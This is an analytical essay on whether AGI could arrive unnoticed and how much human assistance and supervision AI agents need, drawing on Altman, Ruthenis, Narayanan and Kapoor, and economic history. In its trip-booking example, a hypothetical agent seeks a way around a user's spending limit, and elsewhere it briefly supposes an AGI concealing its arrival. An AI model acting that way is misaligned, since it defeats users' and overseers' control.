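# Whether AGI Could Arrive Almost Unnoticed, and How Much Management AI Systems Need

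## The claim that AGI could arrive almost unnoticed, and the reply to it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is about as capable as people across most intellectual work. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military automation and the risks of technology, but almost nobody picked it up. In 2002, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested the same words to researchers who needed a book title, and they adopted them. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) recounts this history. AGI has since become the declared goal of some of the largest AI companies, but people who build or follow AI disagree about what reaching it would look like. Some expect a product launch that leaves most of the public indifferent, with effects that build up over years. Others think AGI would be unmistakable because it would pursue its goals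 by itself, while current systems work only as long as people guide and correct them.

### The exchange of March 2025

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the claim that AGI could arrive almost unnoticed. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published in March 2025, he said his favourite historical analogy for AGI was the transistor. AGI would be plentiful and cheap, it would "diffuse into everything", and having it would not by itself set a company apart. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the most advanced model would be worth more in five years, and Altman said he thought the website would.

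Two months earlier, Altman had said more bluntly on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast that OpenAI could launch the first AGI "and no one cares that much". *Sam Altman says the kid he’s expecting soon will never be smarter* (Dyos, 2025) dates the episode to 6 January. Altman predicted that people would be thinking about dinner twenty minutes after the achievement. Those who repeat his line tend to leave out that he was talking about the short term and that he added, "Long term, everything changes" (*Sam Altman Genuinely Believes OpenAI Will Launch the First AGI*, Analytics India Magazine).

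Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular commentary on AI, answered both remarks in a blog post that March. He objected mainly to the transistor analogy, which treats AGI as a commodity with one set level. Mowshowitz saw no such level, because even among systems that are all "roughly human", it matters a great deal which humans they resemble and in what respects. He also argued that the world would stay recognisable only if progress stalled at a roughly human level, and he knew of no reason why it should. Even if it did, he expected far more change than Altman did. He considered Altman's picture very unlikely, though not impossible.

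Mowshowitz did grant that the first product at the level of AGI might be something like a new version of Deep Research, the OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, and that most people might at first neither notice nor care. People ignore exponential growth until it is upon them, he wrote, and can go on pretending that nothing is changing long after it is too late to turn back. He therefore partly agrees with Altman about how much attention people would pay to AGI's arrival, but disagrees with him about its consequences.

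Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, disagreed with even that. He wrote that working with large language models gives a sense that they must be "babied and managed" and fitted into carefully designed templates, or everything falls apart. An actual AGI, he argued, would exert optimisation pressure "from its own end" to make things work. (Optimisation pressure is the degree to which a system steers events towards a goal, including when something gets in the way.) He expected an AGI to have a "lucidity" that current models lack, obvious enough that nobody chatting with both side by side would confuse them. He also expected the transformative effects to follow almost at once.

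Ruthenis was reporting how the models of early 2025 felt to use. He gave no measurements, and the models have changed a good deal since. He also allowed that AGI's arrival might look uneventful if the companies, or the AGI itself, wanted it to. This exception makes his prediction harder to test, because a quiet year could mean either that there is no AGI or that one is being hidden.

### What Altman had said before, and why

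Altman had been making similar claims for months. In a late-2024 interview with the investor Harry Stebbings, he imagined people saying five years later that "the AGI moment came and went" with "surprisingly little" change to society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AGI would have 'whooshed by'*. His precedent was the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person talking to it cannot tell it from a human. For decades people treated the test as a great threshold, but little changed when computers passed it. This is decent evidence that a famous milestone can pass without much fuss, but weaker evidence about AGI, because doing most people's jobs takes far more than holding a conversation.

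Altman gave his reason that December at the New York Times DealBook Summit. He said AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "it will matter much less", as Heath reported in the Verge article *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. Economic disruption would take longer than people expected because "there's a lot of inertia in society". Perhaps not much would change for the first couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes". His claim is about how fast firms and institutions absorb a technology, and it could hold even if the technology were powerful.

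Heath pointed out that the modest tone suited OpenAI. Its contract with Microsoft contained what was in effect an escape clause once OpenAI declared AGI, and its leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they had earlier called AGI. Ruthenis's instinctive guess was harsher. He suspected that such statements were deliberate falsehoods, meant to keep politicians and the public calm while investors heard a more exciting story. Either motive would be a reason not to take Altman's word for it, but neither would weaken the argument from inertia, which anyone could make and which economists have made about other technologies.

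About a year later, Altman spoke as if the forecast had already come true. According to Windows Central, he proposed on the Big Technology Podcast that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and move on to defining superintelligence. He also conceded that nobody had ever properly defined AGI, which makes it hard to say what had arrived.

### The declarations of September 2026

By the late summer of 2026 Altman was no longer playing down the models. On 2 September he told Axios (2026) that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". He still saw little use for the term AGI, which is consistent with thinking the models momentous. In 2025 he had called it "not a super-useful term", as Fortune (2025) reported, and now, on a podcast, he reportedly called it "an irrelevant marketing term". The source for the podcast quote is weak. It comes from Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares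 the AGI Era*, a blog whose author claims to be an AI model and lists a Guardian article among its sources, but the quote fits what Altman had been saying for a year and a half.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He was more careful in his other remarks, which Siegler (2026) quotes from a report in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. He said that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that people looking back might decide Astra had marked its arrival. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He left readers to judge for themselves, but gave his own opinion, "I think we're there." Siegler concludes that AGI had become a marketing term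 and that Brockman was using it as one. A kinder way to put it is that a declaration no longer had the legal and financial consequences it had while the Microsoft clause stood, when somebody would have had to defend it.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then said outright that "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. The society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists.

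The proposed tests for AGI vary widely. They include Turing's imitation game and the Coffee Test, credited to Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's Employment Test asks whether machines can do paid human jobs. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten very different tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus brought up the list again in his answer to Huang. Astra had done very well on some of the newer benchmarks, but the society had no Astra results for several of the older tests, and for the imitation game it could cite only earlier GPT models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind one of the benchmarks on which Astra excelled, warns against treating a perfect score there as proof of AGI.

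Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an internal model stronger than Astra produced the proposed proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. Independent scrutiny was still to come when the AGI Society wrote. The society raises this as a point of fairness, since one system should not get credit for another's work. It also matters for the idea of a quiet arrival, because it means an ability can first appear with only a company's staff there to see it, before the public launch of any product that has it.

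Huxiu's article concludes, contrary to Brockman, that AGI is not here. It argues that the dispute would have stopped if a system had really crossed the threshold, yet the dispute continues even inside OpenAI, where three executives gave three different accounts of how far along the company was. This argument relies on Ruthenis's premise that real AGI would be unmistakable. Someone who accepts that premise will find it convincing, but someone who agrees with Altman will reply that a blurry arrival would produce just this kind of endless argument. Brockman said more or less the same in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, telling Thompson that OpenAI had once expected a single point in time that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all".

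### How much depends on the definition

OpenAI's charter, as quoted in *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition requires a high degree of autonomy, anyone who adopts it already agrees with Ruthenis that real AGI needs little help. A system that beat most professionals but only under constant steering would not count. The word "outperform" describes what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, so an AGI in the charter's sense could exist for years before firms worked out how to use it.

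OpenAI does not always use this wording. When Astra launched, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gave the company's definition as systems generally smarter than humans, which leaves out the references to work and autonomy. A model could meet this definition and still need a person to assign it every task.

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills, so a long list of things it can already do is little evidence of intelligence. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, holds a similar view. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that he wants a system that has read far less than people have and learns and reasons much better. By that standard, a model that first had to train on the whole internet does not qualify. A model could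 therefore meet the charter's definition by doing most paid work, yet fail this one because it needed enormous training to get there. A quick learner that did not yet know much could meet this definition but be of little use to anyone for a while, so its arrival would attract little notice.

How much management a system needs also depends on whether it learns. A new employee needs much less explained by the sixth month than in the first week, but a system that retains nothing needs the same explanation every time. Thompson suggested to Brockman that continuous learning might be the real mark of AGI. Brockman regarded the mechanism as a detail, and said that letting a model write notes to itself had gone "unreasonably far".

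DeepMind's researchers have proposed a broader framework that rates a system on two scales, the range of its abilities and how well it performs across them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, also separates the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were clumsy but general, and so, he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He and Peter Norvig had already announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. If they are right, AGI has already arrived almost unnoticed. Nearly everyone noticed ChatGPT, but most people took it for a chatbot and did not think it was a historic advance. Altman's prediction is much safer if it means that people will not recognise a product as AGI than if it means that they will not notice the product.

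Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "AGI" means. Under a loose definition, AGI has already arrived without upheaval, but under a stricter one it has not, and nobody can yet say how noticeable its arrival will be. The New York Times's notes to Altman's December 2024 interview, DealBook Summit's *Sam Altman on the Future of A.I. and Society* (2024), define AGI strictly, as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". It is hard to believe that such a machine would matter "much less" than people think, so Altman probably had something more modest in mind.

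### Four claims that can come apart

Some of the disagreement would remain whichever definition of AGI the participants used. It concerns four claims that they tend not to distinguish: that AGI would arrive unnoticed, that its effects would be slow, that a real AGI would need little management, and that current systems need a lot. Management here means all the human work needed to get acceptable results from a system.

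AGI could have fast effects without attracting public attention, at least for a time. A company could use an AGI for its own research for a year and gain enormously from it without the public hearing about it. It is even easier to imagine a launch that makes headlines everywhere but changes few people's working day, because contracts, regulations and habits stay the same.

A system that makes things work by itself won't necessarily have fast effects, because somebody still has to give it access to the bank account, the laboratory or the patient. Ruthenis skips this step in concluding that the effects would be almost instant. If people withhold access, a very capable system will have modest effects, and may look from outside much like a less capable one.

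The claims about management are also separate from each other. Even if current systems need a lot of management, it doesn't follow that an AGI would need little. If AGI means roughly human ability, the obvious comparison is with human employees, and nearly all of them have managers. A system can also need very little management without being general, like a thermostat that runs for years without help. If a current model turned out to need no guidance in bookkeeping, that would be evidence against Ruthenis's description of current systems, but it would leave open whether the model was an AGI.

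### Booking a trip: assistance and supervision

"Babied and managed" covers two kinds of human work, which an everyday errand can illustrate. Brockman's examples of what people will want from AI include booking tickets and haircuts, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) describes OpenAI's launch video, in which Astra books a tennis court. Suppose a woman in Leeds wants to attend a three-day conference in Lisbon and has £900 to spend. She leaves the booking to an agent, an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser, to take actions in several steps. It searches for flights, compares hotels, fills in forms and pays.

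Scaffolding is the software and standing instructions that somebody built around the model to help it. Here it might include a file with her passport details and her dislike of early flights, a template that makes the agent write down the dates before it searches, and an automatic check that the total stays under £900. Many engineers call this a harness, and it is close to what Ruthenis meant by well-designed templates.

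The agent picks an overnight flight but reserves the hotel from the evening of departure, so she would pay for a night she spends on the plane. She spots the mistake and tells the agent to move the booking. Her correction is assistance, meaning human work that makes up for something the system could not do. She would also be assisting if she split the errand into smaller steps or explained that the conference centre is on the far side of the river.

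Then the agent stops and asks her to approve the payment. It is able to pay, but she or the company that made it has decided that it may not spend her money without asking. This is supervision, meaning human work that authorises, checks or limits a system able to act alone. A rough test for supervision is whether she would still want the step if the agent never made mistakes. She would stop correcting hotel dates, but she might well go on approving payments, as careful people do with a competent secretary.

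In real cases, these roles are harder to separate. When she reads the itinerary before pressing the button, she is both giving permission and checking for errors, and a log that recorded only the click would not show which mattered. Scaffolding makes the roles even harder to separate. The template for the dates is assistance that an engineer provided months earlier, and it makes the agent look more independent than the bare model is. The spending limit is also a form of supervision, implemented in code.

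Ruthenis's complaint about current models is about assistance, but his prediction about AGI also concerns what happens when something goes wrong. Suppose the airline cancels the flight overnight. A weak agent reports that the trip is booked, because it did book it. A better one discovers the cancellation, finds another flight, moves the hotel reservation and sends her a message. That is optimisation pressure from the system itself, and she would certainly notice it. An agent that pushed harder still might find that the only remaining seat cost £1,100 and look for a way around the limit. She would then need to give it less assistance and more supervision. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese made the same connection at the Astra launch, where, according to Fried, she told reporters that the more a model can do by itself, the more people need to be able to trust it. The total management required could therefore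 stay level, or even rise, while the system came to need far less help.

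## Theory: why the arrival of AGI could be slow and quiet

Altman expected AGI to arrive slowly because of inertia in society, but he gave this reason only half a sentence. Economists and computer scientists, some of whom think little of OpenAI's forecasts, have argued the point at much greater length. They argue that technologies take time to spread, that AI leaves some tasks undone, that no threshold marks AGI, and that no signal would prompt everyone to react at once. Each of these arguments can be accepted without the others.

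### From invention to use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their case against sudden change mainly on diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention. They use "normal" to include even major technologies such as electricity and the internet. They argue that AI has to pass through the same stages as those did, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades.

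Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision by a person or a firm to use a product. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists changes to procedures, organisations, laws and norms as the last step. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, follow one case from language models to AI code editors to people who use those editors to make simple apps. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital gains nothing from a better model until somebody has built a product on it, the hospital has bought the product and the staff have changed how they work.

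The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn from use. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan told the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that AI can learn to handle unusual cases but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real tasks, "and that's what imposes the speed limit".

Kapoor and Narayanan applied this argument to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that even a system that passed some agreed threshold would need many complementary innovations before industries could use it, so a company's declaration of AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which they read as a description of the world rather than of a system. For instance, whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether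 society lets it run large experiments on people, which Kapoor and Narayanan think it should not. On that reading, no laboratory test could establish that AGI had arrived, and people would have to wait until the system had spread to find out.

One of their examples is out of date. In the spring of 2025 they noted that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel, a task people find trivial. About eighteen months later, OpenAI was advertising Astra with a video of a similar errand involving a tennis court. An advertisement is poor evidence of reliability, but at least some of these gaps seem to close in much less than decades.

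But the argument never depended on weak models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that readers came round to their view because GPT-5 had disappointed them. By November 2026 they were describing the technology in stronger terms. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change limits the pace more than model progress does. In their view, many AI chief executives take the technology's potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, while people who defend existing professions and procedures do the reverse. The missing quadrant in the title is the position of people who take both seriously.

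Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. They go further than many sceptics by asking whether simulated testing or different regulation could make the trials faster. This weakens "decades" as a prediction, because if institutions can deliberately remove bottlenecks, the time needed depends on how hard they try. The three researchers have founded an organisation to help institutions remove them.

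### Electric factories, 1883 to 1929

The usual precedent for slow diffusion is the electrification of factories. The economist Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) used this history to explain why computers had not yet shown up in productivity statistics. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) repeats the paper's main figures. Edison's lamp dates from 1879, and central generating stations opened in New York and London in 1881. Around 1900, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Steam engines still supplied around 80%, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share in American factories reached just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturers probably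 first used electric motors in 1883, so electricity took about 36 years to supply half of factory power.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and one breakdown could stop a whole room. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept everything else. Devine describes a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, where one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor, and in the 1920s many switched to one motor per machine. They then no longer needed overhead shafts and could build lighter single-storey plants and place the machines in the order the work required.

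David and Wright blame the delay largely on how unprofitable it was for owners to replace old plants that still worked. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. Total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital that go into it) had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for some three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups.

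David (2000) generalised from this in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*. A new general-purpose technology needs new plant, skills, forms of organisation, regulation and "habits of mind", which typically take decades to put in place.

The history of electrification supports expecting AGI's effects to start slowly, but not to stay slow. Someone in 1919 extrapolating from the previous thirty flat years would have missed the surge of the 1920s. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that AI's impact may be gradual at first, but that this does not show AI is continuous with past technologies. The 36-year lag does not carry over to AI either. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the surge, because industrial wages relative to prices were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a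 decade earlier, and mass immigration from Europe had ended. Devine also called the switch from steam perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use, so the standard example of delay was quick for an energy transition.

Firms may also make some of the necessary changes before AGI arrives. It would reach them through the same accounts, browsers and data centres as the weaker models before it, and they would already have spent years adapting to AI. Similarly, a better motor spreads quickly through factories that already have the wiring. However, according to the summary *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, David warned in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that inertia might be even stronger than in the age of steam, because information systems, unlike buildings, do not wear out physically, so nothing forces a firm to replace a bad one.

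The most serious reply to the diffusion argument is that an AGI, unlike a dynamo, might be able to redesign a factory. Cotra put a mild version to Narayanan when she asked what would happen if models got better at transferring what they learn from areas with plenty of data to areas with little. They would then need less practice inside each organisation, so AI could spread faster. David Krueger, who works on AI safety, goes further and says that real AI would remove such frictions by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that laws and permissions would remain, but a capable enough system could do much of the work they list, such as building products and training staff.

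### Bottlenecks and Baumol effects

Even a firm that adopts AI at once may gain less than expected, because the tasks AI cannot do limit how much output can rise. Suppose an insurance employee spends eight hours on each claim reading, calculating and writing, and two hours visiting the damaged house. If AI makes the desk work instant, each claim still takes two hours, so she can settle five in the time one used to take. Automating 80% of the ten hours therefore raises output at most fivefold. Automating 95% would leave half an hour per claim and raise output at most twentyfold. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of working time instant, output rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If AI makes the tasks only ten times faster, the gains are smaller.

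| Share of working time that AI takes over | Output if those tasks become instant | Output if they become ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 3.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 6.9 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 9.2 times |
| 100% | no ceiling | 10 times |

Managing the AI is also part of the work that remains. If the employee has to spend an hour per claim checking what the AI wrote, each claim takes three hours, and the gain falls from fivefold to about 3.3-fold. The amount of human attention a system needs therefore partly determines how quickly its effects appear.

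The same thing happens between industries. A simple example is an economy that makes only software and nursing care, with half the workers in each and customers who want the two in fixed proportions. If AI makes software work ten times as productive, and workers move to wherever there is a shortage, total output rises by 82% and software's share of the workforce falls from 50% to 9%. A second tenfold improvement in software adds only another 9% to output, because there is so little software work left to save. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians to play as it ever did. As the improving goods get cheaper, people spend most of their money on the things that hardly improve, so the growth of the whole economy comes to depend on those things.

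Even an astonishing improvement in a small sector barely raises total output. The economist Ben Jones, reviewing a 2021 report on explosive growth, recalled that a farmer in Illinois had harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours with one combine. But agriculture, once about half of GDP, is now only a couple of per cent of it. IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised productivity only after 1830, because the industries that used it had been too small a part of the economy.

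Some forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ enormously because they give different weight to bottlenecks. In March 2025 the policy analyst Dean Ball predicted that AI would add 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points to annual growth for about twenty years, starting in the late 2020s. That would leave the economy 35 to 64% larger than it would otherwise be, and he called his forecast "wildly optimistic". At about the same time the research group Epoch AI released GATE, a model whose default settings produce growth of about 30% a year, enough to double the economy in less than three years. In GATE, more computing power automates more tasks, automation raises output, and investors put part of the proceeds into more chips and chip factories. Because the investors in the model anticipate the returns, they spend trillions before AI has produced much value.

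Epoch acknowledges that GATE leaves out regulatory friction and innovation outside AI, and that its results are sensitive to uncertain parameters. GATE also assumes that people keep control of the technology. Mowshowitz, who found very high growth plausible, worried that without legal and social friction the model leaves out the questions that matter most if progress is not explosive. A commenter on his post pointed out that GATE distinguishes many tasks in production but in effect has only one product for people to consume. Spending therefore cannot shift towards the goods that fail to improve, which rules out Baumol effects between products. Because GATE omits both diffusion limits and shifting demand, the 30% figure is better read as what might happen if neither mattered.

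Bottlenecks alone don't explain Ball's 2% figure, however. The formula limits how far output can rise, but not how quickly. A fivefold increase over twenty years is growth of more than 8% a year, several times what he predicted. For growth to be only 2%, either AI would have to take over a much smaller share of the whole economy's work or firms would have to adopt it slowly. Ball did assume a smaller share, since he said he was thinking only of software. With robotics, he could imagine 10% growth, especially in China.

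Critics also reply that the Baumol argument needs numbers, since someone in a farming society could have used it to argue, wrongly, that 3% growth was impossible. Rapid growth requires only enough progress in whichever sector is holding back the rest, not equal progress everywhere. The logic seems right to me, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether AI will make nursing and house-building productive enough.

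AI could also change a great deal while economic growth stays slow. The economist Dietrich Vollrath imagines AI raising the productivity of farmland tenfold. If people already have enough food, farmers might grow the same amount on a tenth of the land, which would transform the countryside without increasing agricultural output.

### No threshold to cross

Altman and Brockman both came to describe AGI as having no clear arrival date. Kapoor and Narayanan offer an explanation in *AGI is not a milestone*, where they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because nobody could doubt an explosion and the bomb affected the war immediately. They argue that AGI has neither property because no particular level of ability has special significance.

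Abilities also improve unevenly. Suppose one release brings a model up to professional level in programming, another in legal research, and a third, two years later, in planning a conference. Calling the third model AGI would be accurate by some definitions, but the important change for programmers would have come much earlier, and a builder might still be waiting for it. Kapoor and Narayanan think this unevenness is why people reacted so differently to OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen considered it AGI, while others saw marginal improvement. They guess that people had different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between a general ability and a useful product varies greatly by the kind of work. Their 2026 essay with Bommasani describes a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, which would make abilities even more uneven.

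But gradual gains in ability can still have sudden effects. Under the bottleneck formula, the ceiling on output rises by 2% when AI goes from doing 50% of a job to 51%, but it doubles when AI goes from 98% to 99%. An unremarkable improvement that removes the last human step could therefore matter more than all the celebrated ones before it. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly admit that self-improving AI could cause some discontinuities in impact, although they expect diffusion to stay slower and note that definitions of AGI do not capture self-improvement.

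Mowshowitz starts from nearly the same premise when he objects to the transistor analogy, yet he expects upheaval. Without a threshold, people will have trouble dating AGI's arrival, and they could have the same trouble even if the change were very rapid.

### No fire alarm

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, argued that nothing will prompt people to react together to AGI. He began with a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. Most people who sat alone reported it, but most of those who sat with companions who ignored the smoke did not. They didn't want to look foolish by panicking, and they took the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

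A fire alarm solves this problem. Smoke is often better evidence of fire, since most alarms are tests or mistakes, but everyone hears an alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave the building. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent for AGI. He thought each new ability would impress some people while others explained why it was not real intelligence, and it would never become respectable to worry. He also did not trust the people closest to the work to give a warning. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

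The reception of o3 fits this account, and so do the three explanations that OpenAI executives gave for their position in September 2026. Brockman's phrase "AGI era" was about as close to an alarm as a company could produce, but he immediately left everyone to judge for themselves. One objection is that an event could serve as an alarm without settling whether AGI has arrived. Mass layoffs, a serious accident or a government's decision to restrict a model could make people act together while experts still argued about definitions. ChatGPT made AI a public concern without people having to agree on what it was. Another objection is that Yudkowsky's argument explains a failure to act better than a failure to notice, since the people in the waiting room could see the smoke.

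### Which arguments survive an AI that can do every task

Diffusion and bottlenecks are reasons to expect slow effects. They are only indirect reasons to expect low salience, meaning little attention from the public, the press and politicians, because people whose working day has not changed have less reason to care. Slow changes can still be easy to notice, as electric lights were during the slow spread of electrification. The lack of a threshold and the lack of an alarm are reasons to expect low salience, or at least confusion about what has happened, but neither implies slow effects. Yudkowsky wrote his essay because he thought the effects could be catastrophic.

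The bottleneck argument would be weakest against an AI that could do every task, including physical work, at least as well as people, because the formula gives no ceiling when no human step is left. Ball accepted this. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked him whether he thought that even a superintelligence could not raise growth to 10% a year, or that no such system would exist, and Ball chose the second answer. He doubted that AI would be able to do "everything", and his examples of what it would still do worse than people in twenty years included giving massages, tasting food and saying sorry. Some Baumol effects might survive because customers prefer a human musician or nurse, but that is a much narrower obstacle than AI being unable to do the work.

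An AGI could design products, handle unusual cases and reorganise firms, so a lack of those skills would no longer slow diffusion. The need for physical time and permission still would. A drug trial that follows patients for five years would take five years even if an AGI ran it. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. A hospital, for example, could refuse access to an AI that was better than all its doctors. It is harder to say how long people would keep refusing, since rivals who granted access would gain a great deal.

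The threshold argument would hold for most of the progress towards AGI but fail near the end, where the last few per cent of tasks matter so much. Yudkowsky's argument would be weakened least, because it is about people's fear of looking foolish in front of one another, which more capable AI does not reduce.

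## Theory: why real AGI might manage and deploy itself

The case for slow diffusion assumes that people do most of the work of putting AI to use, by building the products, reorganising the office and checking the output. Thane Ruthenis thinks an actual AGI would do much of that work itself. He gave no reasons in his comment on Mowshowitz's post, but he had given them earlier that month in *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), which predicts that large language models will not lead to AGI.

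### Ruthenis's argument

Part of Ruthenis's argument concerns what he calls eisegesis, the habit of reading one's own ideas into a text. Someone brainstorming with a model gets ten suggestions, ignores eight and develops the other two, choosing a sensible meaning wherever the wording is vague. The model then seems clever because of choices the person made. Ruthenis grants that these choices add very few "bits of steering", but he thinks the result still depends on them, because a model left alone picks out the good idea no more often than chance.

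In an online debate in late 2023, he had described a more extreme case, in which a program prints random text and trillions of people each press "rerun" a million times a second, publishing only the pages that happen to contain an important proof. They would produce new mathematics, but nobody would credit the program.

Ruthenis also argues that real agency means staying on target through a long task, even once it no longer resembles anything the worker has memorised. Three months into a project, for example, a programmer is thinking in terms specific to that project. In his view, the models of early 2025 had only a large stock of templates, so software agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough. Bigger models had more templates and took longer to fail.

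His reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. To do long work without help, a system must keep hold of the goal after the work has outgrown every familiar pattern.
2. Language models cannot do this, and users make up for it by choosing, interpreting and correcting.
3. If models had even the beginnings of the ability, the simple programs of early 2023 that let a model prompt itself in a loop would have brought it out. Developers have instead had to build ever more elaborate scaffolding, with little to show for it.
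4. More training of the same kind will not supply the ability.
5. An actual AGI would have it.
6. Therefore an AGI would do for itself what users now do for models, and anyone working with it would notice the difference.

A model's need for hand-holding is weak evidence that it lacks an ability. One commenter pointed out that prompting had never produced the long, self-correcting reasoning of the newest models, but training on problems with checkable answers did, and later just a thousand worked examples were enough to bring it out. Evidently, a model can have an ability that it doesn't use until someone finds the right training. Ruthenis replied that telling a model to think step by step had improved its scores almost at once, whereas no prompt had yet produced even a faint version of agency. That was a fair answer in March 2025, but a good agent could overturn it.

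The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed the claim about training. He argued that a model that learns to prove theorems requiring months of exploration will have to learn which intermediate results are worth pursuing. Ruthenis objected that a model that never reaches a proof has no success to learn from. Kokotajlo suggested starting with short problems and doubling their length every six months. Ruthenis answered, "Prediction: This will somehow not work". He expected models to hit a limit but didn't say at what length, so success on longer and longer problems would make his prediction less plausible without refuting it.

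He thought this whole picture was about 80% likely to be right, and left the other 20% for the chance that some simple trick would bring out agency. He did not expect AI to solve mathematics, but wrote that if it did, he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might fail too.

### What he has said since

Ruthenis had not changed his mind by early 2026. In September 2025, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he said he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He had spent months using OpenAI's o3 for mathematics and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for programming, and both had shown less agency than he expected. He still saw about a 20% chance that such models would transform or destroy the world without being AGI.

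That winter he tried to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a note-taking app from scratch. He began with a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan, then tried a short description that let the model decide the rest. Both attempts needed constant hand-holding and bug reports, and he noticed almost no change since August. Another programmer replied that the same model was a large improvement when he used it on his million-line codebase, where it had converted some 2,000 lines of tests with little steering. Even he said that it did not feel like an employee. The two experiences are compatible, because existing code specifies precisely what the new code must do, whereas a description of an app leaves most of the decisions open.

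Other users of the same product drew the opposite conclusion. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), some technology commentators on X decided in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, because Claude Code could now complete complex programming tasks "with far less human supervision". Ruthenis guessed that such people were using it for a narrow range of tasks, but acknowledged that he might be bad at using it.

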